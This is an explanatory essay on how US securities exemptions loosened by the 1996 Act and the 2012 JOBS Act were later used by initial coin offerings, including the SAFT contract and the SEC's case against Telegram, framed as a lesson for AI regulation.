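# Unintended Effects of Deregulating Emerging Technologies Early: Securities Exemptions, Initial Coin Offerings and AI Policy

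## What did American securities law require before Congress loosened it?

An enabling rule is a law or regulation that permits something previously forbidden or costly, usually to help a specific group or activity. Once it takes effect, people its drafters never considered can also use it, or people can apply it to products that did not exist when it was written. Using a rule in either of these ways is called repurposing. Repurposing can be harmless or even welcome, and the drafters may learn its effects only years later.

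American securities law offers an unusually well-documented case of deregulation. Congress loosened the rules on selling investments in 1996 and again in 2012 to make it easier for companies to raise money. A few years later, people began selling newly created digital tokens to the public in sales called initial coin offerings, or ICOs. Some sellers used the looser rules, some ignored the rules altogether, and some committed fraud. How much the looser rules contributed to this matters beyond finance, because legislators now have to decide how permissive the first rules for artificial intelligence should be.

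### Why lawmakers loosen rules early

The benefits of a new activity are usually easier to see than its harms. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes the typical pattern, in which the benefits are concrete and immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms come late and fall on the public at large. Legislators considering a new rule can hear specific complaints from founders who are unable to raise money, but the people the rule would harm have nothing to complain about yet.

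Waiting also has drawbacks. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote, as quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge did not think control was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he wanted decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily undo, keep several options open, and keep looking for mistakes after the decision.

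Collingridge had technologies like nuclear power in mind, but a permissive rule seems to pose much the same problem. While few people rely on the rule, Congress could amend it without much of a fight but has no evidence of abuse. By the time the evidence comes in, companies, law firms and investors have businesses that depend on it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that the extreme version of the dilemma is false, citing decades of fairly successful environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did best where the technology was new but the way it caused damage was familiar. Fraud is one of the most familiar harms, so legislators who loosened the rules on selling investments could foresee it in general. They were much less able to foresee who would use the looser rules and what they would sell.

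### Four ways to exploit a rule

*A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, by Mahoney and Thelen, explains why rules keep surprising the people who write them. The writers cannot anticipate every situation the rule will apply to, and often someone else enforces it. This leaves gaps between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement, which people with something to gain exploit. A related chapter, *Drift and conversion* (2015), gives the example of the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890. Congress passed it to break up business trusts that acted "in restraint of trade", but corporations persuaded federal courts that union organizing also restrained trade, and used the Act against unions.

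Anyone who wants to know how much blame a rule deserves needs a finer division than "used as intended" and "misused". There are at least four ways to exploit an enabling rule:

- An unforeseen actor uses the rule as written, and meets every condition. In 1990 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of investments, adopted Rule 144A, which by its terms covers only resales to large institutions. Companies soon raised new money through it, by selling to a bank that promptly resold to the institutions. The SEC (2013) put the total for operating companies at $636 billion in 2012. (The example is not perfectly clean, because the SEC did hope from the start that foreign companies would raise money this way.)
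- Somebody stretches the rule with a legal theory, as the corporations did with the Sherman Act. The conduct is lawful if the theory holds up in court.
- Somebody falsely claims the rule. A seller declares that an offering meets the conditions, knowing that it does not.
- Somebody ignores the rule under cover of its existence. The seller files nothing and meets no conditions, but lawful offerings of a similar kind are so common that buyers see nothing odd.

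A person who uses a rule as written has broken no law, so only redrafting the rule can stop them. When someone stretches a rule's meaning, a judge's rejection of that reading may be enough. False claims and disregard for the rule call for enforcement, and in these cases it is hardest to establish how much the rule is to blame. A seller who ignores the conditions of a loose rule might well have ignored a strict one, in which case loosening the rule at most made the violation harder to detect.

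### What counts as a security

The basic federal statute is the Securities Act of 1933. Its definition of a "security" covers stocks, bonds and notes, along with vaguer categories such as the "investment contract", which the Act does not define. Courts still use the definition of an investment contract that the U.S. Supreme Court gave in *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946).

The W. J. Howey Company owned large tracts of citrus land in Lake County, Florida. It planted about 500 acres a year, kept half, and sold the rest to the public in narrow strips, with a single row of 48 trees to the acre. Many buyers were guests at a resort hotel the company ran next to the groves, and most were business and professional people from other states who knew nothing about growing oranges. The company told them that buying a strip made little sense without a service contract, which a sister company offered. Under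 the contract, the sister company took full possession of the land for ten years, tended the trees, pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profit. Owners could not enter the land to market their own crop without the sister company's consent. Of 42 buyers during one period of just over two years, 31 bought less than five acres each, averaging 1.33 acres.

Formally, these were sales of land plus an agreement to look after it, and two lower courts treated them as nothing more. The Supreme Court looked at the substance and held that an investment contract is a scheme in which a person invests money in a common enterprise and expects profits solely from the efforts of others. The label does not matter, nor does whether the thing sold has value of its own. Howey had filed nothing with the SEC, so its offers were illegal, and an honest mistake about the law would not have excused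 it.

Justice Frankfurter dissented. He noted that every buyer had inspected the property and that nine of the 51 had declined the service contract, which suggested that the sale and the service contract were real, separate bargains. He also argued that the possibility of some people using such an arrangement to evade the Act did not justify covering innocent versions of it. His concern is fair, and the majority's approach leaves honest sellers with a good deal of uncertainty. The majority wanted a principle flexible enough to cover schemes that nobody had devised yet. Courts have since applied it to ice machine leases, earthworm farms and chinchilla ranches, according to the Congressional Research Service.

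### Registration and exemptions

Anyone who offers a security to the public must register the offering with the SEC, unless an exemption applies. Registration means filing a detailed statement about the company and its business, so that investors can judge for themselves. Even a bad investment can be registered if it is described honestly. Many businesses find the paperwork and legal fees burdensome.

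Congress accepted from the start that registration was not always worthwhile, because in some situations there is "no practical need" for it or the public benefits are "too remote" (SEC, 2019). The most important exemption covers sales "not involving any public offering", a phrase that the 1933 Act does not define. Ralston Purina relied on this exemption to offer stock to a large group of employees without registering. It argued that all of them were "key employees", which it defined to include anyone "who is sympathetic to management and who is ambitious". The trial and appeals courts accepted this argument, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *SEC v. Ralston Purina Co* (1953). The Court held that the exemption depends on whether the people who receive the offer can "fend for themselves" without the protection of registration, and that a company claiming an exemption must prove that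 it qualifies.

This test was sensible but hard to plan around, since a small company could not be sure in advance which investors a judge would think able to fend for themselves. In 1982, after studying how its rules affected small businesses, the SEC adopted Regulation D, a set of exemptions with clearer conditions. Under its Rule 506, a company could raise any amount from any number of "accredited investors", plus up to 35 others with enough financial experience to weigh the risks. Most buyers received "restricted" securities, which they could not freely resell.

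An accredited investor is a buyer whom the law presumes able to bear the risk of unregistered securities. Individuals could qualify by net worth or income. The SEC first proposed a net worth of $750,000. Some commenters wanted homes and cars excluded, but the SEC included them for simplicity and raised the threshold to $1 million. The income test required $200,000 in each of the two previous years, with the same expected in the current one. Two weeks earlier, the staff had recommended $100,000. The SEC's *Supplemental Memorandum* (1982) described such figures as "judgment calls" that no evidence could settle, and a subcommittee of the state regulators' association agreed with the higher number.

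The test therefore became what buyers owned rather than what they knew. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the standard was meant to keep out people who could not absorb a loss and to simplify fundraising for small businesses. Wealth is a reasonably good sign that someone can absorb a loss. It is a much weaker sign that they can read a balance sheet, and weaker still that the company has shown them one.

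The SEC later added a joint income test of $300,000 for couples, and since 2010 the value of a person's home no longer counts toward net worth. But nobody adjusted the dollar thresholds for inflation, so they became easier to meet. About 1.5 million American households, or 1.8%, qualified in 1983. By 2022, 24.3 million did, or 18.5%, according to SEC staff figures in Cozen O'Connor's *Recent SEC Review of Accredited Investor Definition*. *Drift and conversion* calls it "drift" when a rule stays the same but changing circumstances alter its effect. The chapter's example is a minimum wage that loses value as prices rise. The definition may soon change again, because it is on the SEC's July 2026 rulemaking agenda, with knowledge exams among the possibilities, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The SEC's Ambitious Deregulatory Rulemaking Agenda* (2026).

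Rule 506 also banned general solicitation, which means advertising an offering to the public. The ban covered newspaper and magazine advertisements, television and radio spots, and seminars with an open invitation. The SEC later confirmed that it covered unrestricted websites too. The ban kept most of the public from hearing about exempt offerings. It also made violations easier to spot, because regulators could see advertisements and treat any public pitch for an unregistered investment as a warning sign, whereas checking whether each buyer really had $1 million meant looking at private financial records.

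### Fraud and the states

Securities offerings exempt from registration have always been subject to the law against fraud, as the SEC noted at the start of Regulation D in 1982. A company that lies to a millionaire in a private sale is liable, just as in a registered offering, and the SEC can investigate and seek penalties.

Failing to register and committing fraud are separate offenses. A promoter can illegally fail to register while telling investors the truth, or commit fraud while meeting every condition of Rule 506. Howey's case concerned only registration. The distinction matters for any attempt to trace fraud back to a loosened rule, because the loosening changed who had to register but did not change the ban on fraud.

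The states also regulated securities. Their laws, known as blue sky laws, are older than the federal ones and are the source of the term "investment contract." The *Howey* test follows a line of state cases that includes a Minnesota decision about a tire company. A federal exemption did not by itself excuse a seller from registering with the states, and some state officials could refuse an offering they judged unfair, a power that the 1996 Act cut back. A company selling across the country might therefore have to meet both the SEC's disclosure rules and the separate requirements of several states, and both levels of government could pursue fraud.

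### Tokens and initial coin offerings

Here, a token is a unit that exists as an entry on a blockchain, a shared digital ledger that many computers keep in sync. Depending on what the issuer promised, the holder may get access to an online service, the use of some software, or a share of the profits. Holders can often resell their tokens on online exchanges at market prices.

In an initial coin offering (ICO), a project's promoters create tokens and sell them to pay for the project, often before it exists. Buyers pay in cash or in an established cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin. Filecoin, for example, sold tokens in 2017 to develop a network for storing files, and also offered tokens to people who supplied the storage. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that ICOs raised $225 million in 2016 and between $5.6 billion and $6.5 billion in 2017.

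Whether a token is a security under the *Howey* test depends on the facts of each sale. The requirement that buyers invest money is rarely in doubt, and a federal court in Texas has held that paying in Bitcoin counts. It is harder to decide whether buyers expect a profit and whether that profit depends on other people's work. Somebody who buys storage tokens to store files looks like a customer. Somebody who buys them before the network is running, hoping to resell at a profit once the developers have built it, is in much the same position as the hotel guests in *Howey* who bought rows of orange trees for someone else to cultivate. A single sale can attract both kinds of buyer, which is why the Congressional Research Service declines to give one answer for all ICOs.

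If a token is a security, its seller has the same choices Howey had: register, fit an exemption, or break the law. Lawyers tried to create another option with the SAFT, a contract for the later delivery of tokens, which aimed to keep the tokens themselves outside the definition of a security. But the breadth of that definition also helped token sellers. Rule 506 sets conditions on the buyers and the advertising but almost none on the product, so a token that counts as a security under the flexible *Howey* test can qualify for an exemption that the SEC wrote with shares in small companies in mind.

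## What did Congress loosen from 1996 onward, and for whom?

Congress started with the overlap between federal and state registration. The members who negotiated the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996 called this double system "redundant, costly, and ineffective" in many cases (Congressional Record, 1996). Witnesses had told them that it made raising money more expensive and gave investors too little protection in return.

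### What the 1996 Act freed from state registration

The U.S. Congress, in the *National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996*, created a category called "covered securities". States could no longer require anyone to register a covered security, dictate what its offering documents contained, or block a sale because they thought the investment a bad one. Four groups of securities qualified:

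- securities listed on the New York Stock Exchange, the American Stock Exchange or Nasdaq's National Market
- shares in registered investment companies, which are mainly mutual funds
- securities sold to "qualified purchasers", a term Congress left the SEC to define
- securities sold under certain federal exemptions, including any SEC rule issued under section 4(2) of the 1933 Act

The SEC had issued Rule 506 under Section 4(2), the private-offering exemption that Ralston Purina had tried to use. A company selling under Rule 506 therefore no longer had to register the offering with any state. States could still ask for a copy of the federal notice and a fee, and they kept their power to investigate and prosecute fraud.

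The sponsors named the groups they expected to benefit. Thomas Bliley, who chaired the House committee, told the House that mutual funds would pass their savings on to nearly a third of American families. He also mentioned securities "sold to sophisticated investors", and venture capital and other private funds, which would be able to admit an unlimited number of qualified investors instead of 100. In *Statement on Signing the National Securities Markets Improvement Act of 1996*, President Clinton (1996) added brokerage firms, which had been dealing with dozens of different state rules on capital and record-keeping. He said that states would keep responsibility for "smaller issues".

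The text did not quite match that description. A private sale's exemption from state registration depended on which SEC rule the seller used. Rule 506 set no minimum size and did not require every buyer to be accredited, so even securities sold in a tiny offering to a handful of people of modest means could be covered.

Congress also tied the exemption from state registration to the legal basis of the SEC's rules, without limiting what those rules might later allow. The notices that states could demand had to resemble those in effect on September 1, 1996, but Congress did not fix the conditions of Rule 506 as of that date. If the SEC relaxed the rule, offerings under the relaxed version would also be exempt from state registration.

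The Act also gave the SEC a general power to exempt people, securities and transactions from the 1933 Act, if doing so served the public interest and was consistent with protecting investors. Clinton welcomed this power as a way to deal quickly with individual situations. The SEC could also use it to loosen some limits without going back to Congress.

The final House debate was friendly, with 20 minutes for each side. Jack Fields, the Texas Republican who managed the bill, said that the Senate had hardly engaged with it until that week. John Dingell, the senior Democrat on the committee, supported the bill but blamed the Senate for the loss of extra money and powers to pursue dishonest investment advisers.

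### The JOBS Act of 2012

In 1996 nearly 700 companies held an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public. From 2001 to 2015 the average was about 110 a year, according to *Securities Regulation*, a case for deregulation from the libertarian Cato Institute. Supporters of looser rules blamed much of the fall on the cost of being a public company, especially after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened accounting controls. The Jumpstart Our Business Startups (JOBS) Act, which President Obama signed on April 5, 2012, combined several bills meant to help companies at different stages of growth.

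**Title I, the IPO "on-ramp".** Previously, most companies going public soon had to meet the same disclosure rules as large established ones. Title I created a category of "emerging growth companies", with annual revenue below $1 billion (a figure since adjusted for inflation), and gave them lighter rules for up to five years. According to the law firm Dechert, these companies don't need an outside auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls or shareholder votes on executive pay, and they can delay adopting some new accounting standards. They can also submit a draft to the SEC confidentially and gauge large investors' interest before deciding whether to proceed. Confidentiality also made it easier to raise money privately at the same time, because a public filing counted as advertising, which ruled out most private fundraising, according to Securities Law Blog's *SEC Proposes Simplification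 Of Filer Status Categories*.

Title II of the JOBS Act told the SEC to lift the ban on general solicitation, or public advertising, for private offerings sold only to accredited investors. The SEC did so through Rule 506(c), in force since September 2013. *Capital Raising in the U.S.*, by the SEC economists Bauguess, Gullapalli and Ivanov (2018), notes that the rule ended almost 80 years of regulatory practice. An issuer can advertise anywhere and raise any amount, but it must take reasonable steps to verify that every buyer is accredited and file a short notice, Form D, with the SEC within 15 days of the first sale. The change was meant to help founders who did not already know any wealthy investors.

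Title II also provided that advertising would not turn a Rule 506 sale into a public offering. The rule kept its old legal basis, so the 1996 Act applied to it automatically. It took both Acts to let a company advertise an unregistered investment on television in all fifty states without any state reviewing the offering beforehand.

**Title III (crowdfunding)** let start-ups raise up to $1 million a year by selling shares online to ordinary people through a registered broker or funding portal. Previously, they had to register or find an exemption that hardly ever fit. People with an income or net worth below $100,000 could invest the greater of $2,000 or 5% of that figure a year across all such offerings, while richer people could invest up to 10%, to a maximum of $100,000. Issuers had to file financial statements, and buyers generally had to hold their securities for a year. The SEC's rules,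 Regulation Crowdfunding, took effect in May 2016.

**Title IV, small public offerings.** Regulation A had long let companies make small public offerings with less paperwork, but it capped them at $5 million and every state could still review the sale. Only one company completed such an offering in 2011, according to the Cato Institute. Title IV raised the cap to $50 million, for companies too big for crowdfunding but not ready for a full IPO. The SEC's rules, often called Regulation A+, took effect in June 2015 with two tiers. Tier 2 has the higher cap and requires audited accounts and regular reports, but it is exempt from state registration, which still applies to Tier 1.

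Titles V and VI of the JOBS Act let companies stay private longer. Previously, a company with substantial assets had to start reporting publicly once 500 people held its shares. Congress raised this threshold to 2,000 holders, or 500 who were not accredited investors.

### The warnings and the replies

In November 2011, the House passed the crowdfunding bill by 407 votes to 17 and the advertising bill by 413 to 11. Most of the serious opposition came from outside the House. John Coffee, a securities law professor at Columbia, told senators the next month that one crowdfunding bill could well be titled "The Boiler Room Legalization Act of 2011", after the offices where high-pressure salespeople sell worthless shares by phone.

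John Coates of Harvard Law School said the bills would make raising money cheaper but increase the risk of fraud and make information less reliable. He said no one knew which effect would be larger. If fraud rose enough, investors would demand higher returns from honest companies too, and the bills could reduce the job growth they were meant to increase.

The North American Securities Administrators Association, which represents state regulators, objected to losing the power to review these sales. Its members usually handled small local frauds, and private offerings were already among their most common sources of enforcement cases. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, wrote to senators in March 2012 that the definition of an emerging growth company was so broad that it would remove protections from investors in very large companies.

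The sponsors had answers to some of these concerns. Kevin McCarthy's advertising bill let companies advertise offerings to the public but kept the limit on who could buy, and supporters argued that the old advertising ban mainly protected founders who already had rich friends. Patrick McHenry's crowdfunding bill capped what each person could invest, which limited how much a household could lose to any one fraud. At the signing, Obama promised "rigorous oversight" of the funding websites.

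The critics won some safeguards. Representative Maxine Waters got a duty to verify buyers added to the advertising bill in committee, and Senators Jeff Merkley and Michael Bennet had the crowdfunding title rewritten with stricter disclosure and lower limits for investors. But the definition of an emerging growth company stayed broad, and the states did not regain the power to review Rule 506 offerings. As a result, crowdfunding had the lowest cap and the heaviest safeguards, while Rule 506 had no cap and required a check on buyers and a short form. This arrangement relies heavily on wealth as a sign that buyers can look after themselves.

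The debate was about shares and loans in small businesses. Neither side discussed digital tokens; the first widely recognized token sale came more than a year after the Act became law.

### Looser again, from 2020 to 2026

In November 2020 the SEC raised three of the caps, effective March 2021. The crowdfunding cap rose from $1.07 million to $5 million, the cap for Tier 2 of Regulation A from $50 million to $75 million, and the cap for Rule 504, an older exemption for small offerings, from $5 million to $10 million. Congress had written the crowdfunding cap into the JOBS Act, and the SEC used its general exemptive power from 1996 to exceed that cap. The SEC also removed the crowdfunding investment limits for accredited investors and based everyone else's limits on the greater of their income and net worth instead of the lesser. A separate change in 2020 let holders of certain financial licenses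 qualify as accredited regardless of their wealth.

The table lists the main exemptions after these changes. It follows the SEC's *Overview of Amended Capital-Raising Exemptions*, and the earlier caps come from the SEC's *Overview of Exemptions*.

| Exemption | Cap in 12 months (before March 2021) | Public advertising | Who may buy | Disclosure | Resale | State registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
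| Rule 506(b) | None | No | Accredited investors, plus up to 35 financially experienced others in 90 days | Form D; financial information for buyers who are not accredited | Restricted | Displaced |
| Rule 506(c) | None | Yes | Accredited investors only, whose status the issuer must take reasonable steps to verify | Form D | Restricted | Displaced |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 | $20 million (same) | Yes | Anyone | Offering statement with two years of accounts; exit report | Free | Still applies |
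| Regulation A, Tier 2 | $75 million ($50 million) | Yes | Anyone, with limits for buyers who are not accredited unless the issuer lists the security on a national exchange | Offering statement with two years of audited accounts; regular reports | Free | Displaced |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | $5 million ($1.07 million) | Limited | Anyone, with limits for buyers who are not accredited | Form C with two years of accounts; annual reports | Restricted for 12 months | Displaced |
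| Rule 504 | $10 million ($5 million) | In limited cases | Anyone | Form D | Usually restricted | Still applies |

In March 2025 the SEC's staff made Rule 506(c) easier to use. Issuers had usually verified buyers by checking tax returns or bank statements, or by getting a letter from the buyer's lawyer, accountant or broker. The staff now accepts a minimum investment instead, of at least $200,000 for a person and generally $1 million for a company or fund. The buyer must also state in writing that they are accredited and have not borrowed the money from a third party to make the investment, and the issuer must not know otherwise. This mostly helps funds and larger companies. A start-up that wants $25,000 from each investor still has to ask for the documents. Because the staff made the change in a letter, the SEC could withdraw it without changing any rule.

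The caps have not changed since. The crowdfunding limit was still $5 million in September 2026, according to *Reg A And Reg CF* (Alois, 2026). Participants in the SEC's small business forum that March asked for $20 million, and the agency replied that it would consider the idea when it updates the exemptions (SEC, *Report on the 45th Annual Forum*, 2026). The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, had also told staff to discuss the possible accredited investor exam with the brokerage industry's self-regulator.

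In May 2026 the SEC proposed giving the main on-ramp benefits to many more public companies. It also proposed ending state registration requirements for federally registered offerings, including those of real estate funds that do not trade on an exchange, as Taft's *SEC Proposes New Rules on Public Company Registration and Reporting* explains. State guidelines currently bar non-accredited investors from putting more than 10% of their liquid net worth into those funds.

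In August 2026 the SEC proposed Regulation Crypto Assets, which would displace state authority over the digital-asset offerings it covers (Alois, 2026, *Regulation Crypto Assets*). This time the SEC would be loosening the rules explicitly for tokens, though a follow-up article by Alois describes the new exemptions as largely modeled on Regulation A and Regulation Crowdfunding.

### Did the changes do what their sponsors wanted?

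The best evidence in favor of the on-ramp is *The JOBS Act and IPO Volume* (2015), by Dambra, Field and Gustafson. They compared IPO numbers before and after the Act, controlling for market conditions, and estimated that it led to 21 additional IPOs a year. That is a 25% increase, which implies a baseline of about 84.

The increase was largest among companies with the most to lose from revealing their plans to competitors, such as biotechnology and drug companies. These companies were also more likely to file confidentially and sound out investors first. This supports the view that the Act caused the increase, since a rising stock market alone would not obviously favor companies with secrets. However, investors were unusually keen on biotechnology in those years, and that enthusiasm is hard to separate from the effect of the Act.

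Going public does not seem to have become cheaper. Chaplinsky, Hanley and Moon, in *The JOBS Act and the Costs of Going Public* (2017), studied 312 emerging growth companies that filed for IPOs between April 2012 and April 2015 and found no fall in legal, accounting or underwriting fees. These companies also sold their shares at a larger discount to the first day's closing price than other companies did, which cost their existing owners money. One plausible reason is that investors want a lower price when they know less about a company.

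Annual totals cannot settle the question. IPOs rose from 246 in 2024 to 374 in 2025, according to an SEC release published by Mondo Visione in *SEC Publishes Data On Public And Private Offerings* (2026), and that increase is six times the effect that Dambra, Field and Gustafson estimated.

In 2017 companies and funds raised more than $3.0 trillion without registering, compared with about $1.5 trillion in registered offerings, according to the law blog Free Writings. The amount raised under Regulation D alone grew from $1.08 trillion in 2012 to $1.72 trillion in 2017, according to the SEC's *Market Statistics of Exempt Offerings under Regulations A, D, and Crowdfunding* (2025), and to $2.4 trillion in 2025.

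It would be easy to credit the JOBS Act with this growth, but most of the money goes through Rule 506(b), which still bans advertising. The SEC's *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate* has figures for the year to June 2025:

| Exemption | Raised by companies | Raised by pooled funds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 506(b), no advertising | $378 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Rule 506(c), advertising allowed | $24 billion | $100 billion |
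| Regulation A | $1.2 billion | |
| Regulation Crowdfunding | $235 million | |

Rule 506(c) therefore accounts for about 6% of what companies raise under the two rules and 5% of what funds raise. A company that already knows enough wealthy investors has little reason to advertise, and asking strangers for their tax returns is awkward. The figures cover only a few months after SEC staff relaxed verification, so the share may since have grown. They also leave out some offerings, because an issuer that fails to file Form D still keeps the exemption. Still, the $24 billion that companies raised under Rule 506(c) is 20 times what they raised through Regulation A and about 100 times what they raised through crowdfunding.

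Pooled funds raise most Regulation D money, mostly through the type of fund that the 1996 Act opened to an unlimited number of qualified investors. By the amount of money involved, this was probably the most consequential of the changes. Bliley had presented it partly as a way to get venture capital to small businesses, but venture capital funds held $1.7 trillion of the $31 trillion in private funds at the end of 2024.

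Regulation A recovered from a single completed offering in 2011 to 307 offerings that the SEC cleared for sale in 2022, but the number had fallen to 102 by 2024. Since 2015, Tier 2 has accounted for 81% of these offerings and 93% of the money sought. Freedom from state review is probably part of the reason, but Tier 2 also has the higher cap, and the effects of the two can't be separated using these figures.

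Crowdfunding reached the kind of companies its sponsors described. Of the companies that successfully completed an offering by the end of 2024, 58% were less than three years old, and they had eight employees on average. The median amount raised in 2024 was $114,000. Later, 3.4% of the companies received venture capital, 2.2% were acquired and 0.25% went public, but there is no comparison group to show whether crowdfunding improved their chances. Issuers raised about $1.1 billion through Regulation A and crowdfunding combined in 2024, or $1 for every $2,000 raised under Regulation D.

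## How did sellers of digital tokens come to use rules written for start-ups?

The typical token sale of early 2017 used no exemption. A team published a technical paper about a network it had not built, advertised on websites and social media, and took money from almost anyone. Some teams set up a foundation abroad and called the payments donations, although the donors expected tokens in return. Batiz-Benet, Clayburgh and Santori (2017), in *The SAFT Project*, called this kind of sale the "direct token presale" and warned that it could break American securities, money-transfer and tax law.

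Most of these sellers were ignoring the rules, though lawful private fundraising was common. Ignoring them became riskier in July 2017, when the SEC concluded that the tokens of The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum blockchain, were securities. The SEC did not charge anyone, but it told others raising money this way to follow securities law. Sellers who wanted American buyers now had a reason to look for an exemption.

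*ICOs As Exempt Securities Offerings* (Mola, Wang and Liftik, 2018) compares the three exemptions that allowed nationwide advertising. The average ICO of early 2018 raised $24 million and the median $14 million, far above the crowdfunding cap of $1.07 million. Regulation A allowed up to $50 million from the general public, but the SEC had to clear each offering first. In early figures, it had cleared 81 of 147 applications, and the median wait was 78 days, a long time in a market where competitors could sell out in hours. Rule 506(c) had no cap and no waiting period, and the 1996 Act kept the states from reviewing the sale.

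Limits on resale were a problem for token sellers, because a token that only accredited investors can buy, and that they can't readily sell or spend, is not much use as the currency of a public network.

### The SAFT, step by step

In October 2017 the developers of Filecoin and the law firm Cooley published a solution, the simple agreement for future tokens, or SAFT. They adapted it from the SAFE, a contract that start-ups use to sell a right to future shares. Filecoin had just sold its own tokens only to identified, accredited investors, which Coin Center, in *The SAFT is a reasonable approach to securities law*, described as a very cautious way to proceed. A SAFT sale works like this:

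1. The developers publish a paper describing the network, form a company and look for accredited investors. Because they have usually advertised by then, they rely on Rule 506(c) and verify each buyer.
2. The investors sign the SAFT and pay immediately, in return for a discount on tokens they will receive later. The company treats the SAFT as a security and files Form D with the SEC.
3. The company spends the money on building the network. No tokens are on sale during this time, and the investors cannot transfer their contracts.
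4. The network opens and the company delivers the tokens, which ends the contract.
5. The investors resell their tokens to the public, directly or through online exchanges. The company can sell some of its own tokens too.

The arrangement depends on the assumption that a working token is not a security, even though the contract that promised it was. Batiz-Benet and colleagues based this on the last part of the *Howey* test, which is whether buyers expect to profit from other people's efforts. Buyers plainly do before launch, but the argument goes that by the time the token works, the developers have already done the essential work and the price depends on supply and demand, as a commodity's does. Some buyers will still hope to resell at a profit, but that is also true of people who buy gold.

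If the assumption is correct, the resale restrictions do not apply to the tokens, because the only restricted security was the contract, which no longer exists. If it is wrong, the investors have been distributing unregistered securities to the public on the company's behalf, and the company could also lose its exemption for the original sale.

Batiz-Benet and colleagues acknowledged that no court or regulator had yet ruled on the SAFT. They also thought a working token could still be a security if the developers sold it mainly to people with no use for it, made bold promises about future features, or kept control over its price. The following month, in the Cardozo Blockchain Project's *Blockchain Project Reports*, a group of lawyers convened by Cardozo law school replied that the framework "may create more problems than it solves" for sellers.

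The first sale in a SAFT is close to what Congress had in mind in 2012. A young company without connections to wealthy investors advertises, finds accredited investors and notifies the SEC. A seller who stopped there would be an unforeseen user of the rule as written, and it would be hard to call that an abuse. But the drafters did not anticipate the resale. An investor who buys shares in a start-up normally waits years to sell them widely, often until the company registers an offering and publishes its accounts. A SAFT investor could sell to the public on the day the network opened, without anyone having to publish anything.

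### Who holds the risk

Suppose a company sells SAFTs for 100 million tokens at 10 cents each. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | What happens | Who loses if the project fails now |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | 20 accredited investors pay $10 million | The investors, up to $10 million |
| Notice | The company files Form D | The investors, as before |
| Building | The company spends the $10 million over two years | The investors, and by the end there is nothing left to refund |
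| Delivery | The network opens and the investors receive 100 million tokens | The investors, who can now sell |
| Resale | The investors sell every token to the public at an average of 30 cents | The public, up to $30 million |

Now suppose few people use the network and the token falls to 6 cents. The public's tokens are worth $6 million, so the public has lost $24 million. The investors are $20 million ahead, and the company has done everything its contract required.

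Batiz-Benet and colleagues saw this transfer as a strength because accredited investors carry the risk that the developers never finish, while the public buys a finished product, with consumer protection law to cover defects. That makes sense for people who buy storage tokens to store files. It makes much less sense when the 30-cent price rests mostly on hopes that the network will grow, because the public then takes over a bet on the developers' future work. The early investors are also better protected than the public, since in the example the price could drop by two-thirds before they lost anything.

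No intermediary checks the project either. Rohr notes in the *Hastings Law Journal* that token sellers generally avoid the investment banks and stock exchanges that control access to public markets. They announce sales on Reddit, discuss them on Twitter and in private chat rooms, and leave trading to cryptocurrency exchanges of varying quality.

### How many token sellers used the exemption?

According to the payments news site PYMNTS, MarketWatch searched the SEC's database for Form D notices containing words such as "ICO", "token" and "coin". It found 44 in 2017, with a stated value of just over $2 billion, and 287 in 2018, with a stated value of $8.7 billion. The rise may partly reflect sellers switching from public to private sales once the SEC began suing them.

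These figures are rough. A keyword search misses sellers who never filed and those who described the deal in other words, such as "investment contract". It can also pick up unrelated businesses with "coin" in their names. Stated value is also different from money raised. Sellers report on Form D both how much they are offering and how much they have sold so far, and many file before they know how much they will raise because the notice is due soon after the first sale.

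A few large sales also strongly affect the total. Telegram, the messaging company, filed two notices in early 2018 for $850 million each. If the search caught both, they make up about a fifth of that year's $8.7 billion. Only a quarter of Telegram's money came from American buyers, so the total doesn't measure American investment either.

The other available count, from industry data cited by Mola and colleagues, shows that 36 of 64 new ICOs in March 2018 used SAFTs. This covers a single month, and using a SAFT does not prove that a seller met the conditions of Rule 506(c). Still, more than half of that month's new ICOs used a contract that had been published within the previous six months and that no court had examined. Mola and colleagues noted that the exemptions predated ICOs and that it was an open question whether they suited tokens at all.

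### Telegram

The largest court test of the theory involved Telegram, whose messaging app then had about 300 million monthly users and no revenue. Between January and March 2018 it sold the right to 2.9 billion tokens, called Grams, to 175 firms and wealthy individuals for $1.7 billion. The Grams did not exist yet, and Telegram promised to deliver them when its new blockchain launched.

Telegram sold Grams in two rounds, claiming the Rule 506(c) exemption for both. The 81 buyers in the first round paid about $0.38 a Gram. They agreed not to sell any until at least three months after delivery, and they could not sell the last of them until 18 months after launch. The 94 buyers in the second round paid about $1.33 and had no such restrictions. Telegram's pricing formula put a Gram at about $3.62 on launch day, which would have given first-round buyers a gain of about 850%.

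In October 2019, weeks before the planned launch, the SEC (2019) obtained a temporary restraining order against Telegram. Telegram agreed that its contracts with the 175 buyers, who had paid $1.7 billion, were securities, but said they were exempt. Relying on the same assumption as the SAFT, it argued that people would be able to use Grams as money by the time anyone received them. It said Grams would then be commodities, and any resale would be a separate transaction outside securities law.

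In *SEC v. Telegram*, Judge Castel (2020) treated the contracts, the delivery of the tokens and their expected resale as one scheme, just as the Supreme Court had treated the land sales and service contracts in *Howey*. He judged the scheme as of early 2018, when the buyers paid, rather than at launch. At that point, they could profit only if Telegram built the network and kept supporting it.

The evidence that the buyers planned to resell their Grams was strong. Telegram had approached venture capital firms rather than people who needed a new currency. The buyers got a large discount on the expected launch price, and several said they had bought Grams to make money. Castel also reasoned that nobody who wanted Grams to spend would agree to freeze millions of dollars for up to 18 months.

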